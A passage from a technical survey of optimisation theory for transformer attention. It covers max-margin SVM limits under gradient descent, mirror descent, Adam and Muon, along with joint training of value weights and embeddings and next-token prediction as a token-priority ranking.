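The theorem covers any number of sequences. It requires equal scores for the non-optimal tokens, a low initial loss, and at least as many columns in K and Q as the tokens have dimensions. The original transformer doesn't meet the last condition, because its tokens had 512 dimensions and each head had only 64 columns. Sheen and colleagues also assume that W divided by its smallest logit gap converges. If it does, the limit is a global solution of the nuclear-norm problem restricted to diagonal matrices.

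The extension to general matrices assumes much more structure. Queries of different sequences must be orthogonal, and so must their best tokens. Each query must be parallel to its best token, and the other tokens must form pairs that mirror each other across that line. The singular vectors of K and Q must line up with these tokens from the start. Gradient flow then preserves the alignment and changes only the singular values.

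On such data, however, the limit solves both the nuclear-norm SVM and the Frobenius SVM. Each sequence constrains a different singular value, so the same point minimises both the sum of the singular values and the sum of their squares. The limit has one non-zero singular value per sequence. The evidence that gradient flow is biased towards a small nuclear norm rather than a small Frobenius norm therefore comes from the diagonal theorem.

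A conservation law makes the preference plausible for arbitrary K and Q. Gradient flow keeps KᵀK − QᵀQ constant, so this difference is negligible relative to the size of K and Q once their norms are large. When KᵀK = QᵀQ, half the sum of the squared norms of K and Q equals ‖W‖_* exactly. But results on regression are a reason for caution. Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured in 2017 that gradient descent on a product of two matrices, started near zero, finds the solution with the smallest nuclear norm. Singh (2026) notes in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* that the solution tends to have low rank but does not always have the smallest nuclear norm.

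### Low rank from training or from the model itself

Low-rank solutions could also arise without any bias in training. If the closest fit to most targets had low rank, every good optimiser would find it. Ribot, Alexandr and Seigal (2026), in *Do Neural Models Prefer Their Submodels?*, studied this possibility for attention without the softmax. They found that, for inputs of several tokens and key-query matrices that may have rank two or more, low-rank functions are not the best nearby fit for any whole region of targets that are not themselves low-rank.

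They found one exception, in which the key-query matrix has rank one and the output is a single number. The output depends on the key vector k and the value vector v only through the symmetric matrix S = ½(vkᵀ + kvᵀ). S has at most two nonzero eigenvalues, and they cannot both be positive. If the target requires two positive eigenvalues, the closest fit sets the smaller one to zero, which makes k and v parallel and S rank one.

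To see whether the softmax preserves this effect, Ribot and colleagues trained both versions with Adam for 500 steps on a target whose eigenvalues were 1 and 0.2. Without the softmax, the ratio of S's second singular value to its first fell quickly to zero. With the softmax, it also fell, but more slowly. S combines keys with values, so the experiment does not test the nuclear-norm bias in KQᵀ. The theory does make one explanation of that bias less likely, because in softmax-free attention of higher rank, a low-rank KQᵀ would have to come from the data or the training.

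It is uncertain how far results without the softmax apply to ordinary attention, but they apply better when inputs are long. *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025) trained single layers with and without the softmax on Gaussian inputs and found that the longer the inputs were, the closer the two layers' parameters were. This match depends on attention being spread over many tokens, whereas in the SVM theory attention concentrates on one.

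### Mirror descent and other norms

Training separate key and query matrices instead of their product changes the norm. An optimiser can also change it by using a different measure of distance for each step. Mirror descent applies the gradient step to a transformed copy of the weights and then transforms back. *Optimizing Attention with Mirror Descent* uses a transformation that raises the absolute value of each weight to the power p − 1 and keeps the weight's sign. When p = 2, the method is gradient descent.

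For p > 1, the paper proves that W converges in direction to the solution of an attention SVM that minimises the sum of |W_ij|^p. As with gradient descent, the guarantee holds only if W starts close enough to the direction of a locally optimal solution. The distance to the limit shrinks like an inverse power of log t. This is slower than the rate that Vasudeva and colleagues proved for normalised gradient descent, but the result does not require nearly orthogonal tokens.

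For example, under the constraint 2β₁ + β₂ ≥ 1, the transformed weights start from zero and grow in the ratio 2 to 1, so β₁ and β₂ are in the ratio 2^(1/(p−1)) to 1. A small p concentrates the solution on the more useful entry, and a large p makes the entries more equal. Sign descent, which moves every parameter by the same amount in the direction that lowers the loss, is the extreme case of large p.

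| What is trained | Method | Limiting ratio of β₁ to β₂ |
|---|---|---|
| k and q | Gradient flow | 1 : 0 |
| β | Mirror descent, p = 1.5 | 4 : 1 |
| β | Gradient flow | 2 : 1 |
| β | Mirror descent, p = 3 | 1.41 : 1 |
| β | Sign descent | 1 : 1 |
| k and q, from equal positive values | Sign descent | 1 : 1 |

The last row matters in practice because Adam behaves much like sign descent when its gradients change slowly. Under gradient flow, the factors k and q make the larger entry grow faster. Sign descent gives both entries the same step regardless of their size, so the preference for a sparse solution disappears.

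### Adam and Muon

Many optimisers are versions of steepest descent, which takes the step that lowers the loss fastest among all steps of a given size. The step depends on how we measure size. The Frobenius norm gives the direction of the gradient, and the largest entry in absolute value gives sign descent. The spectral norm, which is the largest singular value, gives a step that keeps the gradient's singular vectors but sets all its non-zero singular values to 1. Muon approximates this last step and adds momentum. Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced it in 2024, and it is now used to train several large language models.

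In the two-by-two example, minimising the spectral norm gives a third solution, the identity. No matrix with W₁₁ ≥ 1 has a spectral norm below 1, and the identity is the only one with norm 1 that also meets the other constraint. Its two singular values are equal, whereas the nuclear solution has only one nonzero singular value. The largest-entry norm does not determine a unique solution here, because all three solutions have a largest entry of 1.

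Gronich and Vardi proved that, in smooth homogeneous networks, Adam is biased towards a large margin in the largest-entry norm and Muon towards a large margin in the spectral norm. With several layers, the norm for Muon is the largest spectral norm of any weight matrix. Both results describe continuous-time versions of the optimisers and guarantee only a KKT point. They assume that the weights converge in direction, the learning rate decays, and the margin stays positive in the limit.

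Neither result covers softmax attention, because it is not homogeneous. However, its logit gaps are homogeneous, of order 1 in W and order 2 in K and Q together. Near saturation, the excess loss is close to a weighted sum of terms e^(−gap), like the exponential loss of a homogeneous classifier. This suggests that the same margins should appear in attention, but between tokens instead of examples. For Muon, training K and Q separately should then make no difference to the norm, because the smallest possible value of the larger of their spectral norms, over all K and Q that produce W, is the square root of the spectral norm of W.

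Turning this into a theorem would require proving that training stays near one selection of tokens when its steps follow a different norm. The cone argument gives the corresponding result for gradient descent. The proof would also have to bound the error of the exponential approximation while momentum mixes current gradients with older, larger ones. For Adam on K and Q, the largest-entry norm depends on the choice of coordinates, so an SVM stated in terms of W alone might not determine the limit.

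A different margin does not necessarily improve predictions on new data. Kim, Song and Yun (2026), in *From Geometry to Generalization*, studied linear classifiers on data with many classes, each a Gaussian cloud around its own mean. Adam evens out the coordinates of each class's weight vector, which leaves the vector at an average angle of about 37° to the class mean. Muon evens out the singular values and also distorts the directions. Gradient descent that normalises each class's update separately recovers the mean directions and predicts new examples better than Adam or Muon. Adam can predict better than this method when the class means and the noise vary along the same coordinate axes, but randomly rotating the data then reverses that result.

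### When Muon loses its spectral bias

Theorems about Muon usually assume that it sets the singular values to exactly 1. The actual algorithm divides the gradient G by ‖G‖_F + ε, with ε = 10⁻⁷ to avoid division by zero. It then applies the polynomial

p(s) = 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵

to the singular values five times, which moves most of them to somewhere near 1. Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026), in *From Spectral to Frobenius*, proved that these details change the limit. For linear classification of separable data, Muon with a fixed number of iterations and a fixed positive ε converges to the Frobenius solution, like gradient descent.

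This happens because the gradient vanishes. When ‖G‖_F is far below ε, the division gives approximately G/ε, whose singular values are tiny. The polynomial is almost linear near zero, so five iterations multiply every singular value by 3.4445⁵ ≈ 485 instead of moving them to 1. The update is then a rescaled gradient descent step, 485G/ε, plus a small error. Wu and colleagues show that these errors have a finite sum, so Muon stays within a bounded distance of gradient descent and approaches the same direction.

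Removing ε is not enough to recover the spectral solution. Suppose the only training example is the diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1. The Frobenius solution has diagonal entries in the ratio 2 to 1, and the spectral solution has equal entries. With the simpler polynomial (3s − s³)/2 and ε = 0, one iteration gives a ratio of 1.57 and two give 1.22, so the limit lies between the two solutions. Wu and colleagues recover the spectral solution by letting the number of iterations grow like the logarithm of the training time. For the polynomial that Muon actually uses, ε must also shrink with the gradient.

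It is unclear how widely this result applies in practice. With inputs of norm 1 and the default settings, the theorem for the logistic loss requires a step size below about 8 × 10⁻¹⁰, and the nearly linear regime starts only when the gradient is well below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. The gradient of a whole language model is normally far larger, but the gradient of a saturated attention layer could become that small. In the two-token example, the slope falls to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ at a logit gap of about 22. If the result extends to attention, Muon would lose its spectral bias in the regime that the SVM theory describes.

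### Rank and singular values in trained models

Experiments on whole transformers support the prediction that Adam weakens the preference for low rank. Singh notes that multiplying K and Q on the right by the same orthogonal matrix leaves KQᵀ and every logit unchanged. With gradient descent or Muon, two runs whose starting points differ only by such a rotation therefore compute the same function throughout training. Adam breaks this symmetry because it scales each coordinate separately.

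Singh tested this on a transformer with two layers and four heads per layer, trained to add numbers modulo 47. Under Adam, two rotated copies of the same network began to differ at the first step. By the end of training, their key-query matrices differed by 56% in relative Frobenius norm. Under stochastic gradient descent, the copies differed only by rounding error.

Singh also measured the effective rank of the change in each head's key-query matrix during training. Effective rank describes how widely the singular values are spread. It averaged 12.3 for stochastic gradient descent, 17.1 for Adam, and 14.2 for a version of Adam that uses one scale for all parameters. Most of Adam's extra rank therefore comes from scaling the parameters separately.

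In a regression problem with a hidden 40 × 40 matrix of rank three, the same change to Adam had a larger effect, reducing the effective rank of the solution from 14.5 to 5.4 and the error in recovering the hidden matrix from 0.57 to 0.20. Muon recovered the hidden matrix better than gradient descent when the matrix had rank exactly three, but worse when more than about 4% of the matrix's squared norm lay outside its three main directions. This result does not conflict with a spectral margin, because regression can end at a finite solution, while the margin applies to weights that grow forever.

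These models had no weight decay. Chen, Li and Liu (2025) analysed Muon with weight decay in *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints*. Each step adds η(O − λW) to the weight matrix W, where η is the learning rate, O has spectral norm at most 1 and λ is the strength of the decay. When the spectral norm of W exceeds 1/λ, the decay outweighs the update, and each step multiplies the excess by at most 1 − ηλ. Training therefore ends up searching for a low loss among matrices with spectral norm at most 1/λ. The logits can no longer grow without bound, but the limit is loose when the decay is weak. With λ = 0.1, K and Q can each reach a spectral norm of 10.

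Chen and colleagues compared the singular values of the query, key and value matrices in a Llama model with 0.5 billion parameters. They report that Muon produced regularised distributions and AdamW did not, but they describe the difference only qualitatively. The result is consistent with a limit on the largest singular value, but it does not test for a small nuclear norm because it concerns the separate matrices, not the product KQᵀ.

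A low stable rank is weak evidence that training has found a low-rank solution in the sense of the nuclear-norm SVM. Stable rank, a common measure, is a matrix's squared Frobenius norm divided by the square of its largest singular value. Some trained models look low-rank by this measure. *Q-First* (2026) reports a stable rank of 47.6 in a model with 1,024 dimensions, where the value matrices had about three times the stable rank of the query and key matrices. But cutting the query and key matrices down to rank 48 raised the model's loss by 1.92 bits per byte, and even cutting them to rank 512 raised it by 0.15, so the model still depended on the small singular values.

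### Why Adam trains transformers faster than gradient descent

The margin results describe the solution Adam converges to, but practitioners use Adam mainly because plain gradient descent trains transformers much more slowly. One explanation, proposed by Jingzhao Zhang and colleagues in 2020, is that noise from small batches of text occasionally produces extreme gradients, and adaptive steps limit their effect. But in 2023 Frederik Kunstner and colleagues reported that the speed gap persists with full-batch gradients, which don't have this noise, and that sign descent with momentum closes most of it.

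Another explanation is that most words in a text are rare, and gradient descent learns them slowly because they contribute little to the average gradient. Kunstner and colleagues presented evidence for this in 2024. In *Muon Learns Facts Better*, Li, Di and colleagues (2026) found a related imbalance even when all answers are equally common. Their softmax-free attention layer learns facts that combine a subject and a relation, such as France and "capital of". When there are more subjects than relations, each subject appears less often than each relation. Gradient flow then takes about √(S/R) times as long to learn the subjects as the relations, where S and R are the numbers of each, or about twice as long with 64 subjects and 16 relations. An idealised version of Muon learns both at about the same time.

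For sign descent, an idealised version of Adam, the order of learning depends on the token vectors. Some choices of vectors remove the delay, and others reverse it so that the model learns subjects first. This agrees with a 2025 finding, which Singh cites, that Adam trains transformers less well after a random rotation of their parameters. An explanation of Adam's advantage must therefore depend on the coordinates, unlike a comparison based only on gradient length or the singular values of W.

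A third group of explanations concerns curvature and saturation. Yushun Zhang and colleagues argued in 2024 that the loss curvature differs so much between parts of a transformer that no single step size suits them all. Adaptive steps also compensate for the tiny gradients that saturated attention produces, as normalised gradient descent does. These mechanisms can act together, and nobody has established how much each contributes in a large language model.

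## What changes when the value weights, output layer and embeddings are trained as well?

With a fixed output layer, the optimal tokens are known before training starts. If the output vector v is trained as well, the optimal tokens depend on the v that training produces. A growing v can also drive the loss to zero, whereas with v fixed the loss stays above the positive limit L*.

### The tokens that give the widest classifier margin

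Tarzanagh and colleagues studied joint training through the regularisation path. They minimised the logistic loss over all v and p with ‖v‖ ≤ r and ‖p‖ ≤ R, and let r and R grow.

Suppose attention selects token α_i in each sequence. Training the output layer v is then an ordinary linear classification problem. When the length r of v is large, the best v points in the direction of v̂, the hard-margin SVM solution that separates the selected tokens by label. The margin of this classifier, 1/‖v̂‖, is the label margin. The loss is then roughly exp(−r × label margin), so the best selection for large r is the one with the largest label margin. Optimal tokens are therefore defined by the label margin instead of a fixed score.

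For example, suppose every sequence contains the token y_i a, where the vector a is the same for all sequences, and all other tokens are shorter than a. Selecting y_i a in every sequence gives a label margin of ‖a‖. Any other selection or mixture gives a smaller margin, because the dot product of a token with a unit vector cannot exceed the token's length.

The first theorem assumes that a query can separate the optimal tokens, and that leaking attention reduces the label margin by at least ν times the largest leak in any sequence, for some ν > 0. Then v approaches the direction of v̂, and p approaches the attention SVM solution for the same tokens. A leak of size q multiplies the loss by at least about e^(rνq), so p must minimize the largest leak, which, as with a fixed output layer, means maximizing the smallest logit gap.

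The assumption about leaks fails if some selected token lies well away from the classifier's boundary. Such a token can lose some attention without reducing the label margin. Tarzanagh and colleagues illustrate this with three sequences of two tokens in the plane. Each sequence contains the non-optimal token (0, 0), and v̂ is (0, 1). The following coordinates reproduce the behaviour in their figure:

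| Sequence | Label | Optimal token |
|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | (0.5, 1) |
| B | +1 | (1, 1) |
| C | −1 | (1, −1) |

All three optimal tokens satisfy y_i v̂·x = 1, so all are support vectors of the classifier. The attention SVM requires 0.5p₁ + p₂ ≥ 1, p₁ + p₂ ≥ 1 and p₁ − p₂ ≥ 1. The constraints from sequences A and C determine its solution, (1.33, 0.33).

The figure then moves the token in A up to (0.5, 1.5). This leaves v̂ unchanged, but the classifier's output on that token is now 1.5 instead of 1. Sequence A can therefore give a third of its attention to (0, 0) and still reach 1. That takes a logit gap of only log 2 ≈ 0.69, which is negligible when p is long. So p approaches the solution of a relaxed SVM:

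minimise ‖p‖ subject to p·(k_iα_i − k_it) ≥ 1 for every t ≠ α_i if x_iα_i is a support vector of v̂, and ≥ 0 otherwise.

The relaxed solution is (1, 0), whereas the original constraints would give (1.25, 0.25). Sequence A no longer influences the direction of p, but all its attention still ends up on the optimal token because its logit gap is 0.5 per unit of p's length.

The relaxed theorem assumes that attention on the chosen tokens tends to one, and derives only the directions. Both theorems concern the regularisation path, which can select different tokens than gradient descent does, even when the output layer is fixed. Tarzanagh and colleagues left joint gradient descent as an open problem.

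### Joint gradient descent on Gaussian tokens

Vasudeva and colleagues solved a special case. Each sequence has two independent Gaussian tokens, one longer than the other by a factor c. The label is the sign of the longer token's dot product with a hidden vector. Training starts from v = 0 and W = 0 and uses the exponential loss.

Both tokens in a sequence start with equal attention, so the first update of v is proportional to the sum of y_i(x_i,long + x_i,short) over all sequences. In high dimensions the tokens are nearly orthogonal, so the score a token gains from this update comes almost entirely from its own term, which is proportional to its squared length. The longer token's score is therefore about c² times the shorter one's, and this difference makes later updates favor attention on the longer token. Vasudeva and colleagues prove that the difference in score keeps growing, that attention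 on the longer token never falls, and that W approaches the direction of the attention SVM solution Ŵ.

The theorem requires d to be at least of order n⁴. With so many dimensions, the hidden vector hardly affects the first update, so this example illustrates memorising sequences more than finding a feature they share.

The guarantee for the direction is

1 − cos(W(t), Ŵ) ≤ ε + C/log t,

where C depends on ε, and t must exceed an exponential of a power of 1/ε. This is far slower than the rate for a fixed output layer, mainly because of the step sizes. Step t has length η/(t + 1) for W and η/(t + 1)^(2/3) for v. The total distance that W can travel is therefore about η log t, while v can travel about 3ηt^(1/3). With η = 0.1, W would need about 10⁴³ steps to reach a length of 10. The training loss, which depends mostly on v, falls at least as fast as exp(−c′t^(1/3)) for some constant c′ > 0.

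Vasudeva and colleagues need the shrinking steps because the loss is no longer smooth once v changes. The 1/log t rate therefore comes from their step-size schedule, and joint training with other step sizes could be faster. For the output layer, they guarantee only that the label margin in the limit is at least a quarter of the maximum, which is weaker than convergence to v̂.

### Trained values make attention concentrate

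The earlier model of Varre and colleagues is simple enough to analyze exactly. Its output is β = Vs, where V is a value matrix with trainable columns v₁, …, v_p and s = softmax(a) is the vector of attention probabilities. The output is correct when β*·β > 0 for a fixed unit vector β*, and the loss is log(1 + exp(−β*·β)).

Only the projections u_j = β*·v_j affect the loss. They act as token scores that change during training. Let ū = s₁u₁ + … + s_pu_p, and let h = 1/(1 + e^ū), the size of the loss's slope. By the chain rule, gradient flow obeys

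du_j/dt = h s_j, da_j/dt = h s_j(u_j − ū).

The plus signs in this system follow from Varre and colleagues' derivation, and the theorems depend on them. The paper prints minus signs, which would make the loss rise. The projections change attention in the same way that fixed scores did, but each projection now also grows in proportion to the attention on its column.

If two columns have projections (1, 0) and equal attention, then ū = 0.5 and h = 0.378. Both projections grow at the rate 0.189 because their attention is equal, while the logits change at the rates +0.094 and −0.094. After one step of size 1, the projections are (1.189, 0.189) and the first column has 54.7% of the attention. On the second step, its projection grows by 0.177 and the other by 0.147, and this faster growth will raise the first column's attention further.

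The two-column case has an exact solution. Let D = u₁ − u₂ and g = a₁ − a₂, and measure time on a clock τ that advances at the rate h. Then

dD/dτ = tanh(g/2), dg/dτ = D/(1 + cosh g).

Dividing the first equation by the second gives D dD = sinh g dg, so D² = 2 cosh g − 1 for this starting point. When g is large, e^g is close to D². D grows like τ because tanh(g/2) tends to 1, so the second column's attention falls like 1/τ².

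The slope h is about e^(−ū), and ū grows at nearly the same rate as τ, so τ grows only like log t, where t is ordinary time. The losing column's attention falls like 1/(log t)².

| Time t | Attention on the first column | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 0.40 |
| 10 | 76% | 0.13 |
| 100 | 93.2% | 0.011 |
| 10⁴ | 98.5% | 10⁻⁴ |
| 10⁶ | 99.4% | 10⁻⁶ |
| 10¹² | 99.86% | 10⁻¹² |

When the token scores are fixed, the attention on a worse token falls like 1/t. Training the value weights slows this decay, because the growing projections reduce the loss by themselves and remove the gradient that trains attention.

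Varre and colleagues prove the corresponding results for any number of columns, starting from equal attention and distinct projections. The order of the columns never changes, and the gaps between their projections widen. The loss tends to zero, and all the attention goes to the column with the largest initial projection. For every other column j,

s_j/s₁ ≤ 1/(1 + δτ/p),

where column 1 is the one that starts ahead and δ is the smallest initial gap between projections. A sharper lemma gives the rate 1/(log t)² found above. The projections of the other columns stay bounded, so V becomes close to a matrix of rank one. In the two-column example, the second projection levels off at about 1.45.

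The proof follows the difference between any two columns i and j. With A = e^(a₁) + … + e^(a_p),

- u_i − u_j grows at the rate h(e^(a_i) − e^(a_j))/A;
- e^(−a_j) − e^(−a_i) grows at the rate h(u_i − u_j)/A.

If column i starts ahead, each difference makes the other grow, so neither can return to zero.

The task does not require any of this, because the loss also goes to zero under uniform attention if all the columns equal cβ* and c grows. Gradient flow stays at uniform attention if all the projections start exactly equal, but any difference between them grows.

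The margin argument of Tarzanagh and colleagues also supports concentration here. If ‖V‖_F ≤ r, the largest possible value of β*·Vs is r‖s‖, which is r when one column has all the attention and r/√p when attention is uniform over p columns. This maximum is the same whichever column has all the attention, and in training the initial values determine which column that is.

Normalisation matters because it makes the columns compete. In simulations by Varre and colleagues, attention did not concentrate this way when they applied a sigmoid to each logit without normalising. Dividing the squares of the logits by their sum could produce one-hot attention, while dividing the logits themselves by their sum usually did not. With squared error, the clock τ stops at a finite value, so attention concentrates only partially. Concentration was stronger on ill-conditioned regression problems, where the error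 takes longer to vanish.

To test whether attention becomes concentrated in a small transformer, Varre and colleagues built a classification task in which every token reveals the label, so any distribution of attention works. If attention is concentrated, changing a single token should be enough to reverse the model's output. Such changes often reversed the output of a model with one softmax layer and one head, but did so less often as they added heads and layers. They propose the same mechanism as a cause of attention sinks, tokens that attract most of the attention without being informative.

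The theorems rely on every gradient with respect to β pointing along β*. A real transformer applies the same value matrix to many inputs with different targets, and its keys depend on the tokens. A column's early lead on one input could then be a disadvantage on another.

### Embeddings that learn which words matter

In language models, the token vectors are also trainable. *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens* keeps v fixed at length 1 and trains the query p and the embedding E_s of each word s. The embeddings take one gradient step and then stay fixed while p follows gradient flow.

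At a small random start, attention is nearly uniform and the output is close to zero, where the logistic loss has slope −½. One step of size η therefore changes the embedding of word s by approximately

(η/2) α_s v,

where α_s is the number of times s occurs in positive sequences, minus the number of times it occurs in negative ones, divided by the total number of tokens nT. The query hardly changes.

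Suppose there are four reviews of five words each. "Excellent" appears once in each of the two positive reviews, "awful" appears once in each of the two negative ones, and every other word is equally common in both classes. Then α is 0.1 for "excellent", −0.1 for "awful" and 0 for the rest. After the step, v·E_s is about 0.05η for "excellent" and −0.05η for "awful". Multiplying by the labels makes both scores about 0.05η, while other words score about zero. The important words are now the optimal tokens, although v started as an arbitrary vector.

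The theorem covers data of this type, in which each sequence has one word found only with its label and all other words are balanced. It requires η ≥ 4n²T², which is 1,600 in this example. At that value, the important words get a score of 80, so even uniform attention produces an output of 16 in the right direction and a loss of about 10⁻⁷. If attention to the important word later fell to zero in one of the four reviews, the loss would rise to roughly (log 2)/4 ≈ 0.17 or more. This cannot happen under gradient flow, which never increases the loss.

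The paper proves that the length of p goes to infinity, but its result that p selects every important word also assumes that the direction of p converges. Even then, an irrelevant word could tie with an important one for the highest logit. The paper rules out a tie among all words, which is enough to exclude this case when the vocabulary contains only one irrelevant word. If there are more, the proof needs the margin assumption mentioned earlier.

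For the four reviews, the theorem requires more than 10⁶⁶ dimensions, but the pattern appears to hold under much weaker conditions. In a two-layer model with all parameters trained on IMDB and Yelp reviews, the alignment of a word's embedding with v and with the query varied with how unevenly the word appeared across the two labels.

### Which part learns first?

Three papers seem to disagree about the order in which attention and the output layer learn. One finds that attention lags, another finds that attention settles before the output layer, and the third describes attention as learning quickly and the value weights as learning slowly.

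Whether the scores or the attention logits grow first depends on the initialization. If the output layer starts at zero, every token has a score of zero, so attention has no gradient. The scores must grow first, in proportion to t, and the attention logits then grow in proportion to t². The order is reversed in the value-softmax example, where the projections start unequal and attention starts uniform, so g grows like τ/2 while the gap between the projections widens by only about τ²/8.

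In *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs*, Han and Ghoshdastidar (2026) studied a task where this order is necessary. The model must decide whether a word contains a particular symbol, which it has to learn from the labels. There are d possible symbols, and words have random lengths with no upper limit. Under uniform attention, one occurrence in a word of length m contributes only 1/m of that symbol's output weight, so no single weight works for all lengths, and attention has to pick out the symbol.

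Training attention and the output layer one at a time can fail. Suppose attention takes a single step of any size from uniform, and the output layer is then trained as well as possible. For d ≥ 9 and any initial output weights, there is some target symbol for which the loss stays above a positive constant. The initial output weights are chosen without knowledge of the target, so they may give attention no useful signal. Training only one of the two layers also fails.

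The schedule proven to work for every target has three phases: one output step, one attention step, and then output training to convergence. The first step raises the target's output weight above the others, which sets the direction of the attention step. The theorem requires a very large attention step. For 50 symbols and a final loss of 0.01, the step size must exceed 20,000, compared with 1 for the final output phase.

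Joint gradient descent followed a similar order, although no schedule imposed it. With 50 symbols, the target's lead in attention reached 0.1 at step 31 and 0.9 at step 127, and the output weights separated earlier. The output layer also learned before attention on four of five further tasks. The three-phase schedule matched joint training on all but one task, which required detecting two symbols with four heads. On that task, training attention alone reached 94% accuracy, about the same as the three phases (93%). Han and Ghoshdastidar suggest that random output weights already favoured a target symbol in some heads, so attention could start learning at once.

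Huang, Liang and Yang (2025) analysed the remaining task, even pairs, in *How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition*. The model reads a string of a's and b's and decides whether ab and ba together occur an even number of times, which is true exactly when the first and last letters are equal. Huang and colleagues describe a first phase in which attention and the output layer both grow quickly. In the second phase, attention barely changes, while the output layer grows like log t towards the maximum-margin classifier of the attention outputs.

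Their theorem concerns which part finishes first, so it is compatible with the argument about which part starts first. From zero weights, the score of the first token grows in proportion to ηt, whereas the proven lower bound on the main attention gaps is of order η²t². In Han and Ghoshdastidar's runs on the same task, the output layer leads briefly, but attention saturates before the output layer finishes.

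Attention stops changing so abruptly in the theorem because its step size drops between phases. Huang and colleagues divide the logits by a constant λ, which is at least of order L² for strings of length up to L. They train W with step size ηλ in the first phase and η in the second, and this change alone slows attention by a factor of λ. The gradient with respect to W also contains 1/λ, so each step moves a logit by at most order η/λ in the first phase and η/λ² in the second.

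The same formulas limit how far attention can move. The first phase lasts about 1/(ηL) steps, so the logits move by at most order 1/(λL), or about 0.001 for L = 10 if we ignore constants. Attention therefore stays close to uniform in the theorem. The small departure from uniform makes the outputs linearly separable, and the output layer then learns to separate them. In the paper's experiments λ is only 2, so attention can move much further.

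Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Gradient Dynamics of Attention*, look at the later part of training. For a full attention head with cross-entropy loss, they derive the same kind of feedback as Varre and colleagues. Attention moves towards values that reduce the error more than average, and each value changes in a direction that reduces the errors of the queries that attend to it. Once all the attended values are about equally useful to a query, the gradient for its attention logits vanishes. The values still have a gradient as long as some error remains, so they can keep changing after attention has settled.

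Agarwal and colleagues compare this to expectation–maximisation, which fits clusters by alternately assigning points to them and moving their centres. They present the comparison as an analogy and do not prove that one of the two parts learns quickly and the other slowly.

One experiment tested whether slow learning of the values holds training back, using sequences of eight symbols in which each symbol tends to repeat. Raising the learning rate for the values from 0.01 to 0.1 let the model reach the baseline's final loss in 430 steps on average instead of 1,000. This is consistent with the idea, but the experiment did not include a run with the higher rate on all parameters, so larger steps in general might have helped just as much.

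## What does training do when the best output mixes several tokens?

In most of the theory so far, one token per sequence ends up with all the attention. This result follows from assuming a linear output layer and a loss that falls as the attention-weighted average of the token scores rises. If the output layer is nonlinear, training examples disagree about the right token, or the loss penalises overshooting a target, the best attention may cover several tokens.

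### Curved output layers

Tarzanagh and colleagues give an example in which attention has to mix. They add a penalty to the linear output layer, so that h(x) = v·x − λ‖x‖², and use a positive label, the loss ℓ(u) = −u and orthonormal tokens. With γ_t = v·x_t, the output is

s₁γ₁ + … + s_Tγ_T − λ(s₁² + … + s_T²).

The penalty is λ if one token has all the attention, but only λ/2 if two tokens share it equally.

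If three tokens have γ = 1, 0.8 and 0, moving a small amount ε of attention from the first to the second lowers the attention-weighted average of γ by 0.2ε and reduces the penalty by 2λε. Selecting the first token alone is therefore optimal only up to λ = 0.1. Between λ = 0.1 and 0.9, the optimal attention is split between only the first two tokens. At λ = 0.5, the three attention weights are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.

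To produce the ratio of 0.6 to 0.4, softmax needs the first logit to exceed the second by log 1.5 ≈ 0.41, and no more. To bring the third token to zero, its logit must fall infinitely far below the others. Under gradient flow from the origin, the three logits approach

R(1/3, 1/3, −2/3) + (0.20, −0.20, 0),

with R going to infinity. The first part removes the third token and the second sets the proportions of the other two.

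Tarzanagh and colleagues propose that this is the general pattern:

W(t) ≈ W_fin + ‖W(t)‖_F W̄.

The finite part W_fin makes the logit gap between any two selected tokens equal to the logarithm of the ratio of their attention. The matrix W̄ has length 1 and points in the direction of the solution to a generalised SVM:

minimise ‖W‖_F subject to (x_it − x_iτ)ᵀWz_i = 0 if t and τ are both selected, and ≥ 1 if t is selected and τ is not.

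The equality constraints keep the growing part from changing the proportions of the selected tokens. If only one token per sequence is selected, there are no equality constraints and the problem reduces to the attention SVM.

The proof covers much less than the proposal. It treats the attention probabilities as free variables and shows that, for suitable scores and λ, the best ones are non-zero on at least two tokens but not all. Tarzanagh and colleagues tested whether gradient descent follows the formula only by experiment. They used an output layer that adds up the positive coordinates of the attention output. This function is convex, so with a positive label its maximum lies at a single token, and training tended to select one. They therefore studied random problems that included negative labels, which make the function concave. On these problems, the ordinary attention SVM predicted the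 direction of W poorly. The generalised SVM did much better, and adding the finite part raised the average correlation above 0.99 in the higher dimensions.

That agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the test used the selected tokens and their proportions from the trained model, fitted the size of the growing part to W, and excluded problems where some token's attention was neither clearly zero nor clearly positive. The formula describes the shape of W once the mixture is known, but doesn't predict which tokens a training run will mix.

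### Next-token prediction as a ranking of tokens

Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) prove the split into a finite and a growing part for one model of next-token prediction in *Mechanics of Next Token Prediction with Self-Attention*. Their model uses the last token of the input as the query and keeps the output layer fixed. Every copy of the correct next token scores 1 and every other token scores 0. The correct token must appear in the input. If s_y is the total attention on its copies, the loss is −log s_y.

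The training data define a token-priority graph for each possible last token. For every sequence with that last token, the graph has an arrow from the correct next token to each other token in the input. An arrow from a to b means that a had priority over b in at least one sequence. There may also be an arrow from b to a, because b may be the correct next token in another sequence that contains a. A strongly connected component is a largest possible group of tokens that can all reach one another along the arrows. Tokens in the same component have no strict order. If a can reach b but b can't reach a, then a has strict priority over b.

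A corpus of three sequences is enough to show both relations:

| Input | Next token | Arrows |
|---|---|---|
| a b c | a | a → b, a → c |
| b a c | a | a → b, a → c |
| a b c | b | b → a, b → c |

All three inputs end in c, so they share one graph. Its components are {a, b} and {c}, and a and b both have priority over c. The average loss is

−(2 log s_a + log s_b)/3,

which is lowest at s_a = 2/3, s_b = 1/3 and s_c = 0. Attention discards c and mixes a with b in the proportions in which they came next.

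If the token vectors are orthonormal, gradient flow changes the three logits at the rates 2/3 − s_a, 1/3 − s_b and −s_c. The gap between a and b settles at log 2 ≈ 0.69. The logit of c falls as long as c has any attention, and that attention shrinks like 2/(3t). The SVM for this graph requires equal logits for a and b and a gap of at least 1 to c. Its solution is (1/3, 1/3, −2/3), the same as in the example with a curved output layer.

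Li and colleagues prove that gradient descent behaves this way from any starting point, for every dataset that meets their assumptions. The length of W goes to infinity and its direction converges to that of the graph's SVM solution, while the part of W that compares tokens within a component converges to a unique finite value. If no token has strict priority over another, gradient descent trains only this finite part.

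There are no locally optimal directions to get stuck in, because the loss is convex. If the correct token has logit a_y and appears m times, then

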